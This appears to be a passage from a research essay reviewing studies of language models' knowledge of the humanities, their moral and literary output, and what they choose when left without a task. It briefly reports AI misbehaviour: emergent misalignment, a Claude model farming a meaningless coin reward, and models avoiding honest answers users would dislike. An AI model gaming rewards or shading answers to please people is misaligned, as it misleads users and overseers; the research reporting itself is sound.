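Evidence from other models suggests that such documents can work, within limits. Tice and colleagues found a narrow effect, which implies that a developer who wants a curious model should describe curiosity specifically. The animal experiment implies that the effect may fade unless later training maintains it.

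### Whether philosophy or literature would improve a model's values

None of these experiments varies the amount of philosophy or literature in a model's training text and then tests whether its values become broader or better. The closest is a further test by Tice and colleagues, who rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a cheerful and loyal artificial companion. The rewritten novels came to 881 million tokens. In another set of almost 29,000 stories, a virtuous character had an unfamiliar symbol for a name.

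Both sets worked much worse than the ordinary documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that much of the text in stories is about scenery, plot and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply an example from a river journey to a decision about its own successor. The ordinary documents also resembled the test much more closely.

The stories did seem to help when the researchers told the model that it *was* the character with the symbol for a name. It then chose harmful actions less often than the baseline, but the researchers had also removed other text about AI from its training data, which lowers the rate by itself. If the stories did contribute, the result fits the explanation that emergent misalignment depends on the character a model adopts. A novel contains liars as well as saints, and a model has to predict both. What it learns about kindness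 may affect its own choices only if something connects the kind character with the role it plays.

This experiment tested how stories about good machines affect a model's answers to questions about AI safety. It doesn't show how training on *Middlemarch* would affect a model's advice on a failing marriage. Two existing models could help answer that, though so far they have been tested on knowledge. Gonçalves and colleagues trained SHARE only on the humanities and social sciences. TypewriterLM got almost 98% of its text from Harvard's digitised books, a collection with far more philosophy and literature than the web.

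TypewriterLM also illustrates a difficulty with the experiment. The books that developers can use most freely are old, and they may bring the values of their time with them, as talkie's answers about spanking and interracial marriage show. A model trained on more nineteenth-century novels might become more attentive to people's motives and also more certain that a wife should obey her husband. To separate the effect of literature from that of its age, researchers would have to add old novels to one model's training data and equally old engineering manuals, sermons and railway reports to another's.

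Researchers would also need separate measures of whether a model's values are broader and whether they are better. Its values are broader if it takes more kinds of consideration into account in its own advice. Whether they are better depends on a moral standard, and people who have read a lot of philosophy don't agree on one. Some tests would still be less controversial than others, such as checking whether the model notices the interests of someone the user has forgotten to mention.

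## How current models perform in philosophy, psychology and the arts

Nearly all released language models are trained to predict text and then post-trained. If this training had taught them only technical knowledge, they should do much worse in history or ethics than in physics. Tests can check this, but they only measure what a model knows or produces when asked.

### Examination scores by subject

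Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. The first models tested on it scored below 9%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

That score mostly measures technical knowledge. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper describing the exam, reports that 41% of the questions are mathematics and 9% are humanities or social science. The organisers banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation, so the humanities questions resemble technical ones. One asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm, which a model could identify without being able to explain why people read the psalm.

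The exam also hides differences between subjects, because the organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Suppose a model could answer 90% of experts' questions on Roman history and 50% of those on algebra. After the organisers removed the questions it got right, it would score zero in both subjects.

Marking is also unreliable because some of the official answers are wrong. Alibaba researchers rechecked the whole exam (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass at first, 37% had a wrong official answer. In the humanities and social sciences, as in engineering, the checkers usually couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

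The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 33% to 43%, so some of its apparent mistakes were due to errors in the exam. But Zhai and colleagues attempted corrections only in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computing, where they could settle disputes. Comparing subjects on the corrected exam would therefore tend to favour the technical ones.

An older exam is better for comparing subjects. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 multiple-choice questions at graduate level, including 347 on philosophy and 1,676 on literature and the arts. (It files psychology under education, with 87 questions.) These are some models' scores, in per cent:

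| Model | Science | Engineering | Philosophy | History | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 61.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 55.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 61.7 | 56.4 | 51.0 | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40.7 | 42.8 | 52.7 | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 43.2 | 47.2 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 59.9 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 55.2 | 52.5 |

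GPT-4o scored 12 points higher in history than in science, while o3-mini scored 25 points lower in history than in science. The difficulty of the questions could explain GPT-4o's gap. The exam's makers labelled 43% of the science questions as hard, but only 0.4% of the history questions. GPT-4o answered 57% of all easy questions correctly, 49% of medium ones and 24% of hard ones. If only difficulty mattered, it would have scored about 54% in history and 39% in science, which is close to its actual scores.

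The same calculation for o3-mini predicts 54% in history and 56% in science, so difficulty explains almost none of its gap between the two subjects. OpenAI built o3-mini as a smaller, cheaper model for mathematics, science and code. The larger o1, which OpenAI also trained to reason at length, has almost no gap. The most likely explanation is that a smaller model can store fewer facts. A model can sometimes use reasoning to derive a formula it lacks, but not a historical fact such as the terms of a treaty.

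DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most relevant model to the question of whether a self-learning AI would absorb the humanities. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, mainly on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers. It scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant made from the same base model, by about 12 points in science, 12 in literature and the arts, 11 in history and 20 in philosophy. Some of this gain came from having room for much longer answers. Still, long training with rewards for technical problems clearly hadn't erased the model's knowledge of the humanities. R1, which had further training on written examples and other rewards, gained a few points in science and lost a few in history and literature.

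A model can also pass a test by recognising the questions. The questions in the MMLU benchmark have been on the web for years. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording them lowered six models' scores by an average of 7 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. However, other signs of memorised questions were most common in technical subjects and least common in the humanities. Ethics questions may depend more on their exact wording than equations do, so rewording may have made some of them harder.

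Results on longer tasks, which experts mark against a list of criteria, don't show a general weakness in the humanities either. In *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83% in the humanities and social sciences and 66% in law. But each field has its own tasks and criteria, so experts may have marked the humanities more leniently.

### School subjects in Urdu

A large and consistent gap does appear when the humanities belong to a culture less well represented in training texts. In *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 26,389 multiple-choice questions in Urdu, on which guessing would score 25%. Most of the questions were originally written for Pakistani schools and examination candidates. The humanities questions cover subjects such as Urdu literature, the Urdu language and Islamic studies.

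| Model | Science, mathematics and computing | Humanities | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.5% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 74.3% | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 72.9% | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.4% | 67.3% | 30.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.1% | 55.9% | 35.3 |

The models understand Urdu well enough to answer physics and psychology questions in it. Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights, scored 96% in physics, 90% in psychology and 63% in the humanities. Newton's laws and the stages of memory are the same in Urdu and English textbooks, so a model can learn them from English text and use them in Urdu. But it can't learn who wrote a particular Urdu couplet from an English textbook that never mentions the poet.

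Tabassum and colleagues warn that their design can't separate the effect of training texts from those of question difficulty, the mixture of sources and errors in the answers. Asking the same models about Wordsworth and Dickens in Urdu would be one way to separate them. High scores would mean that the models lack knowledge of Urdu literature in particular, while low scores would suggest that literature itself is harder to transfer between languages.

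The gap also varies widely between models that are almost equally good at science. Gemini's score shows that a model can learn most of this material, so the 30-point gap in DeepSeek's model isn't due to a limit of the technology.

### Moral advice

Researchers test models' moral advice by asking people to compare it with human advice without telling them which is which, because no exam can establish whether such advice is good. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compares answers from people and three models to 100 dilemmas. Each answer had to offer either a compromise between the two obvious choices or a reframing, meaning a new way of seeing the problem. Human compromises won 29% of their comparisons and human reframings won 24%, where 50% would mean equal quality. People came closest to matching the models on the feasibility of reframed solutions, winning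 43% of comparisons.

Earlier studies found that the public likes models' moral writing too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's higher on most qualities, including trustworthiness. They also identified which evaluations came from a computer more often than chance, possibly because GPT-4's were better written.

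*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The roughly 900 American participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct on average.

These studies test whether people approve of a model's advice, and "correct" means that the raters agreed. An answer can win approval by being patient, well organised and careful to mention everyone's feelings, and post-training rewards those habits. Appiah, by contrast, writes for newspaper readers who expect a definite opinion and some wit. The ratings also don't show which considerations would guide the model if it had to act instead of advising someone else.

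### Philosophical argument

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year study of philosophy students and scholars in China, which began with 16 participants. Each year the participants wrote questions that they thought would best distinguish a person from a machine. Eleven philosophy professors and the latest GPT model answered the questions, and the participants rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

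| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025 the model led on all six of the group's criteria, with its largest lead in coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and its smallest in originality (3.8 to 3.6). In interviews, the same people insisted that the model lacked originality. One of them challenged its defence of free will by drawing an absurd conclusion from it. The model repeated its first points and added an irrelevant theory. He thought a human scholar would have recognised the force of the objection and changed approach.

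These results are compatible, because the ratings covered single answers and the interviews covered conversations. Wide reading can be enough for a first answer, but a reply to an unexpected objection has to address that specific objection. The ratings are also weak evidence of a real lead, because many of the judges were students, each professor answered only one question, and a 0.2 difference in originality between so few people could easily be chance.

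In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected 951 criticisms of short, mostly philosophical arguments and rated them by hand to test whether models can tell a good argument from a bad one. One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

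Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a criticism that three human raters scored 0, 0 and 0.05, and called it excellent. The criticism was that the first premise of an argument about Aunt Dahlia already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. A good criticism is that the second premise brings in the morality, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

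Cooper and colleagues found that models did much better than chance overall at ranking criticisms of the same argument. They measured how often a model put two criticisms in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes where the human ratings were further apart. GPT-5's error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers, and newer and larger models generally did better.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, though. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086, but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. The SuperGPQA results suggest otherwise, since R1-Zero gained more in philosophy than in any other subject in the table. But that exam includes questions on logic,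 and every question has a correct answer. A model judging an objection has to notice what is wrong with it, and if it misses the flaw, reasoning for longer may only lead it to defend its mistake at greater length.

A model could also score well on the ratings by recognising the style of writing, because the long criticisms that the researchers wrote were nearly always strong and the machine-written ones were disproportionately weak. One person, Emery Cooper, supplied about two thirds of the ratings.

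Rewarding a model for arguing well doesn't solve this. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small Gemma model that wrote eight moral arguments for each prompt as a philosophical scholar. The model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. Training then favoured the winning arguments. According to the paper, this made the model "decisive but pliable".

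A harder test, the *AI Philosophy Competition*, invited essays written mainly by AI on any philosophical subject, with a $3,000 prize for the best. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce the results at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, calls the judges good but points out that many work in fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. Entrants could discard any number of bad essays before submitting one, so even a brilliant winner would have been selected by people. The entrants' reports on their methods should show how much selecting they did.

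### Beliefs, emotions and human choices

The usual test of whether a child or a model can follow another person's beliefs is a story in which someone believes something false. For example, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but can't see inside. If a model answers that Sam expects chocolate, it may have kept her belief separate from the truth, or it may have learned the answer from similar stories in psychology papers.

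In *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman changed the bag to transparent plastic. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam would believe it held chocolate, so it had been relying on the familiar story. Later models did better. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on hints, false beliefs and other social puzzles. GPT-4 matched or beat the human average on most of them, but did poorly at recognising when a speaker had said something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that it could work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to an answer.

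Models had an even clearer lead on tests of emotional understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. These tests describe a situation and ask what someone feels, or which response would be best. Often one option sounds like a counsellor's advice and the others sound like things people say in anger. A model can pick the counsellor's option by its tone, and a high score doesn't show that the model would notice anger in a long conversation without being asked.

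In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model specialised in predicting what people will do. They took a Llama model with 70 billion weights and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The records describe gambling games, memory tests and other tasks, and list what each participant chose at every step. For people whose records it hadn't trained on, Centaur predicted choices better than psychologists' own models of those tasks in almost every case. It could still predict people's choices when the researchers changed the story around a task.

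Since Centaur predicts each choice from the ones before it, it can exploit habits that have little to do with the task. A participant who has pressed the left-hand key nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the key stands for. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, a critical study from the same year, removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur's predictions got worse, but on some tasks they still beat the psychologists' models. Its success therefore shows that human choices contain regularities that existing theories miss, but not that the model reaches those choices the way people do or shares their preferences.

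### Poems and stories

The newest of the literary comparisons, *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), tests interpretation. Speakers of 14 languages read summaries of five stories in their own language and chose between two possible morals. Across more than 2,100 choices, they consistently preferred morals written by models to those written by people. They also strongly preferred a moral written for that story to one taken from another, so they weren't just choosing whichever sentence sounded wisest. However, this is a limited test of interpretation, because a moral is a single sentence with a well-known form, and a story doesn't have to have one.

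How readers judge a model's creative writing depends heavily on who they are and what the model was trained on, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon showed in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with graduate training in creative writing and three leading models imitated 50 prize-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some with the same training and some without, compared the passages blind.

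When the models were given ordinary instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality (1 means no preference, and lower values favour the human writers). Lay readers had no such clear preference. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. After this training, the trained readers preferred the model, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for closeness to the author's style.

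The experts had therefore been reacting to a real feature of the standard model's writing. Its pretraining had presumably included work by many of these authors, but post-training had given the model a style of its own, which further training on a few books by one author replaced. The result fits the earlier finding that developers can improve a model's fiction by changing its rewards. It doesn't show that a model could write a good novel, because a 450-word passage needs no plot and human authors had already invented the styles.

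*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,634 people tried to tell poems by ten well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the second, 696 people rated the poems, and the imitations scored higher on most qualities, including rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery think that non-experts found the imitations easier to follow and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence.

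The lay readers reported which poem they enjoyed on a first reading, which is a different question from which poem is better, so their answers were not necessarily wrong. T. S. Eliot wrote for people who would read him several times, and readers who have done so have more to compare. A fairer test might ask lay readers to spend a month with both kinds of poem and then choose which to keep.

### The same metaphor from every model

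*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) examined whether a model keeps writing the same thing, which comparing texts two at a time can't reveal. The study draws on 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and covers more than 70 models. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers fell into two groups. In the larger group time was a river, and in the other it was a weaver.

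The resemblance between different companies' models is more surprising than the repetition within each model, which may be expected. It means that a user who switches to a competitor will still find time compared to a river. The companies train their models on overlapping web text, and sometimes on one another's output, then reward them according to similar ideas of a good answer. The web contains thousands of other metaphors for time, and a model that has learned to predict web text must be able to continue them. The models have lost mostly the tendency to produce these metaphors, rather than the ability. GPT-5.5's moral verdicts, which were much more uniform than those of a model trained on old books, follow the same pattern.

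This sameness bothers only someone who has seen several of the results. A reader who gets a single birthday verse may be delighted with it, but a magazine editor who receives 300 of them will not be.

Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational Hermeneutics* that cultural work needs a different kind of test. Most tests assume that good answers converge, but several conflicting readings of a novel can be valid at once, and a poem that resolved every ambiguity would lose much of its interest. The researchers want tests that people take part in, that are repeated as circumstances change, and that record the setting as well as the output. Such tests would be slower and their results harder to compare, but they might catch a model that gives everyone the same reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, which an accuracy score would not penalise.

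### Fluent answers and understanding

Some people would not accept any of these scores as evidence that a model understands philosophy or art. A professor of metaphysics in the study by Meng and colleagues said that a model can analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself", the world as it is apart from how we experience it, but questioned whether it can feel separated from that world, as a person may when life goes wrong. On this view, philosophy begins in such experiences, and a system without them has no philosophical problems of its own, even if it writes well about human ones.

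A teacher can't inspect a student's experience of Kant, so she asks questions the student couldn't have prepared for. If the student answers them well, she concludes that the student understands. It seems unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard. Understanding in this sense also comes in degrees, so a model might have a good grasp of Kant's argument about lying but a poor one of why it troubles people.

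The objector can answer that the teacher knows more about the student than the answers reveal. She knows that the student has been lied to and has a brain like hers. A model learned from an enormous record of how people sound when they understand something, so the right words are weaker evidence that it understands. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) makes a related point about trust. A sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers usually can't check everything. A respected colleague's effort to find the right words gives them a reason to take a difficult passage seriously, and they have less reason to do so if the colleague merely approved a machine's draft.

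Tests can't settle whether a model has experiences, but they can rule out particular shortcuts. The transparent-bag test did this for GPT-3.5, and the reworded ethics questions did it for part of the MMLU scores. An examiner could do the same for philosophy by asking a model to defend Kant's view of lying, then changing the example so that the murderer telephones instead of coming to the door, then raising an objection that nobody has published. If the model can say which parts of its defence still hold and which it must give up, it isn't reciting a memorised argument.

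## What models turn to when nobody gives them a task

A model that can explain Kant when asked may never mention him otherwise. To find out what models turn to on their own, researchers give them free time, as psychologists do with people, or have them choose between tasks. All the models in this section learned from human text and were then post-trained, so the results don't apply to systems that learned only from their own practice.

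### Free essays and free time

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models from ten developers to "write about anything you want", 20 times each. Llama 3.3 70B then described each essay's tone in its own words, choosing "contemplative" for 336 of the 400 essays (84%). The next most common label, "whimsical", applied to 19. Memory was the main theme of 38 essays and attention of 28, and silence, stillness and imperfection were also common. The models seldom wrote anything informative or instructive, though that is mostly what users ask them for.

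Nine of the models always reason at length before they answer, a habit that developers train largely with rewards. These nine wrote 180 essays. Across all the models, 64 essays had a tone other than contemplative, so at least 116 of the nine models' essays, or 64%, were contemplative. Their reward training therefore hadn't replaced contemplative writing with manuals and proofs.

However, an essay can have a contemplative tone without being about philosophy, and one of the essays was about fungi. The labels came from a single model, which was also one of the 20 writers. The themes varied much more than the tone, and even memory accounted for fewer than a tenth of the essays.

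The same models behaved differently when they had tools. Wang and colleagues gave each model 20 "free time" sessions of up to ten turns, with a command line, web search and a page reader. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape produced by a short formula. They also often chose Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models misused the tools and stopped early.

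A model may write about stillness when given a blank page and draw fractals when given a command line. Each setting makes some activities easier than others, and neither shows that the model has a favourite subject it pursues everywhere. The Mandelbrot set, a fractal, is also hard to classify as technical or non-technical, because it belongs to mathematics but most people compute it to look at it.

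### How a choice becomes a score

Free writing shows only what a model does first, so Wang and colleagues ranked the alternatives by having the models choose between pairs of questions. They took 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories such as explaining a concept, fixing a problem, giving relationship advice and making an ethical judgment. They added 20 "leisure" questions based on the models' free writing. To write these, Llama read an essay and made up a question that might have prompted it. The essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special.

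The researchers gave each model 900 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair always came from different categories and appeared in random order. The model wrote A or B on the first line and then had to answer the question it had chosen. The researchers call the result a revealed preference because the choice has a consequence, unlike a statement about what the model would like to do.

They then gave every question a score, R, that best explained the choices. If question A comes first, the probability that the model chooses it is

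P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + b)/400))

where b measures how strongly the model leans towards whatever comes first. Suppose A scores 100 and B scores −200. A model with no lean would choose A 85% of the time. A model with a lean of 200 points would choose it 95% of the time if it came first, and 64% if it came second.

Some models leaned heavily toward a question because of its position. Given two questions with equal scores, Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the second 84% of the time. Random ordering lets the researchers estimate this lean and exclude it from the scores, but these models' choices clearly depended on the order of the questions as well as their content.

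The leisure questions scored highest for nearly every model, followed by requests to explain a concept and to fix a problem. Product recommendations and ethical judgments scored low for all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically more than 600 points, which means the model would choose the top one 97% of the time. The models' rankings of the categories were also similar, with a median correlation of 0.79.

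This supports the idea that the free essays reflect a stable tendency, because the models chose similar subjects when they had a practical alternative. But a language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the rest. Wang and colleagues tried to hide the difference by copying the style of real Quora questions, including careless ones, but the models might still have recognised something familiar in the leisure questions.

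The low scores for ethical judgments don't necessarily mean that models avoid ethics. A question scored 310 points lower if the person asking would probably dislike an honest answer, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only 14% of the time. Many requests for a moral verdict are questions of this kind. Post-training also discourages models from taking sides, and GPT-5.5, as described earlier, often commented on a moral question instead of answering it.

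Another experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 40 or 80 items. At similar output lengths, models chose the short version more often for sorting words or converting temperatures than for writing metaphors or crossword clues. This difference was larger in more capable models. The experiment included no interesting mathematics, so it doesn't show that models favour the arts over science. When Wang and colleagues used realistic work tasks, those from professional, scientific and technical services scored well and those from real estate scored badly.

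### What successive Claude models choose

Anthropic had already run a similar test on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, using tasks on different topics, including science and the humanities. The model strongly avoided harmful tasks and favoured tasks that let it choose what to do, but showed no consistent preference between topics.

Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from April 2026, seems at first to lean towards the humanities. Anthropic had it choose among 3,600 tasks and carry out its choices. Its 20 highest-rated tasks included working through ethical and personal dilemmas, describing its own inner workings, and inventing worlds and languages. The top tasks of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, were more technical and included debugging and mathematical proofs.

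Follow-up experiments suggest that the subject is less important than this implies. Mythos Preview chose to construct a new system of music, mathematics or ecology as readily as a new language. When Anthropic reduced the language task to making a simple vocabulary list, the model became much less likely to choose it. The favourite tasks were all complex and new. A system with this tendency would turn to philosophy, music or mathematics when they offered a difficult problem.

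The model's choices also differed from its judgments of what would help people. When Anthropic reworded the instructions, most versions produced rankings that correlated with the original at 0.73 to 0.89. When Anthropic asked which task was most *helpful*, the correlation fell to 0.48. In one case, Mythos Preview chose to design an art experience about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter. In its reasoning, it described the filter as more useful and the artwork as "genuinely captivating".

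Both research teams tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got apparently opposite results on ethics. Ethical dilemmas were among its favourite tasks in Anthropic's test, while Wang and colleagues found that it avoided ethical judgments. But the tasks differ. Anthropic's dilemmas typically come from someone who has to make a decision, such as an employee who has evidence of fraud in a drug trial and fears that reporting it will put 340 colleagues out of work. A Quora question may call only for a verdict. Scores also depend on the alternatives, and Anthropic's list included sabotage and harassment, which raised the scores of everything else.

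These preferences have continued to change. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, the model favoured creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Since preferences differ between successive models from the same company, one model's ranking is weak evidence about AI in general.

### Philosophy at a price

A preference is more convincing if a model keeps to it even when that means giving something up. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested this with three Claude models in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They first asked each model what it wanted to talk about, using three wordings of the question 100 times each.

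The wording of the question made a surprising difference. Invited to discuss "any topic you like", Claude Opus 4 wrote mostly about liminal spaces (places of transition, such as tidal pools) and sometimes about glowing sea creatures. When the researchers asked what it would *most* like to discuss if it could select anything, it most often chose consciousness. Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured consciousness when asked the second way, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 favoured AI and creativity.

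Tagliabue and Dung then built a virtual house with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to the model. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could walk around, read letters, answer them or wait.

In a second version, entering the favourites room cost 20 coins, while coding and repetitive tasks cost 10 each and criticism cost 2. The model received 200 coins to spend. In a third version, rooms paid the model instead, with 20 coins for entering the criticism room and only 2 for the favourites. The table shows the average number of letters the two newer models read per session:

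| Model and version | Favourite topics | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, no coins | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4, favourites cost most | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4, criticism pays most | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4, no coins | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4, favourites cost most | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Sonnet 4, criticism pays most | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

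Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each read more than twice as many letters on their favourite topics as on coding. Opus 4 still read its favourites most under both sets of prices. Sonnet 4's preference nearly vanished when its favourite room became expensive, and it read more criticism when that paid. Sonnet 3.7 showed hardly any preference between the rooms when they were free, despite its stated interests, and overwhelmingly chose criticism when that paid.

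Nobody had told the models what the coins were for. Sonnet 4 once collected 1,162 of them by repeatedly triggering the reward without reading any letters. Its interest in philosophy was evidently weaker than its tendency to raise a score, even a useless one. Confusion may explain part of the change in the paid version, because Sonnet 4 often did not understand that one payment let it keep reading.

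This experiment is the most direct comparison between philosophy and code for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and both models favored philosophy when neither topic had a price. But the philosophy was about minds like theirs and came in letters written to them, so the experiment doesn't show that either model would have paid to read other philosophy, such as Hume on causation.

### Two copies in conversation

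Anthropic also connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them little more than permission to do as they pleased. In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon discussed consciousness and their own existence. They then turned to gratitude, cosmic unity and phrases from Eastern spirituality, often ending in emoji or silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies used the word "consciousness" an average of 96 times per conversation. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

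Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" state. In automated safety tests, where the model had a task or a role to play, about 13% of interactions also reached it within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended with "the gateless gate stands open".

Later Claude models behaved differently. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 of these conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The spiritual ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 mostly discussed whether the copies were performing for each other, and 57% of its conversations shrank to exchanges of single emoji.

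These figures overstate the fall in talk of consciousness. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about uncertainty, and the copies were uncertain about their own experience, which is still a topic in philosophy of mind. Typically, one copy opens by asking what the other's experience is like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. In one conversation, the two copies wrote a sonnet about a function that calls itself, then spent many turns trying to say goodbye without managing to end the conversation.

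The models rarely pursued any subject for long. Some conversations began with a small project, but the models dropped it within a few turns and began repeating themselves. A person really interested in consciousness would presumably read about it, or at least change their mind about it, but two copies of a model without tools can only draw on what both already know. Neither the Mythos 5 card nor Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on these conversations, so the cards don't show whether the pattern continued to change.

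Mythos Preview also returned to particular philosophers. It brought up Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, in several unrelated conversations about philosophy, and when people asked for more, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." It also favoured Thomas Nagel, whose essay "What is it like to be a bat?" asks whether we can know another creature's experience. It had cited him when choosing the artwork over the water filter. These are anecdotes without counts, and in Fisher's case the users had raised philosophy first. They suggest that the model has favourite philosophers more than that it tends to introduce philosophy.

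When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview nothing but "hi", its replies were confused for about seven turns, and then it usually began producing its own entertainment. This included long serial stories, one of them a play in Shakespearean style about two cows and a crow that bears a grudge. The user hadn't asked for a story, but the model had to send some reply, and "hi" gave it very little to respond to.

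### Agents with a notebook, agents with an office

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking actions with tools and seeing the results. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six leading models a memory for storing notes and a way to message a human operator, but no access to the web or files. Each model did three runs of ten cycles, with the output of each cycle becoming the input to the next. The instructions, which ended with "Enjoy!", told each model that it had no task, existed in cycles and must choose what to explore.

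In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. OpenAI's o3, for example, studied ant colonies, invented a search method that marks bad routes as well as good ones, and wrote a program to test it. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its next action would be to send a message, then read its notes instead and called the failure an "exciting discovery". In the remaining seven, the model philosophised about its own nature. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.1 went from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced, to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness.

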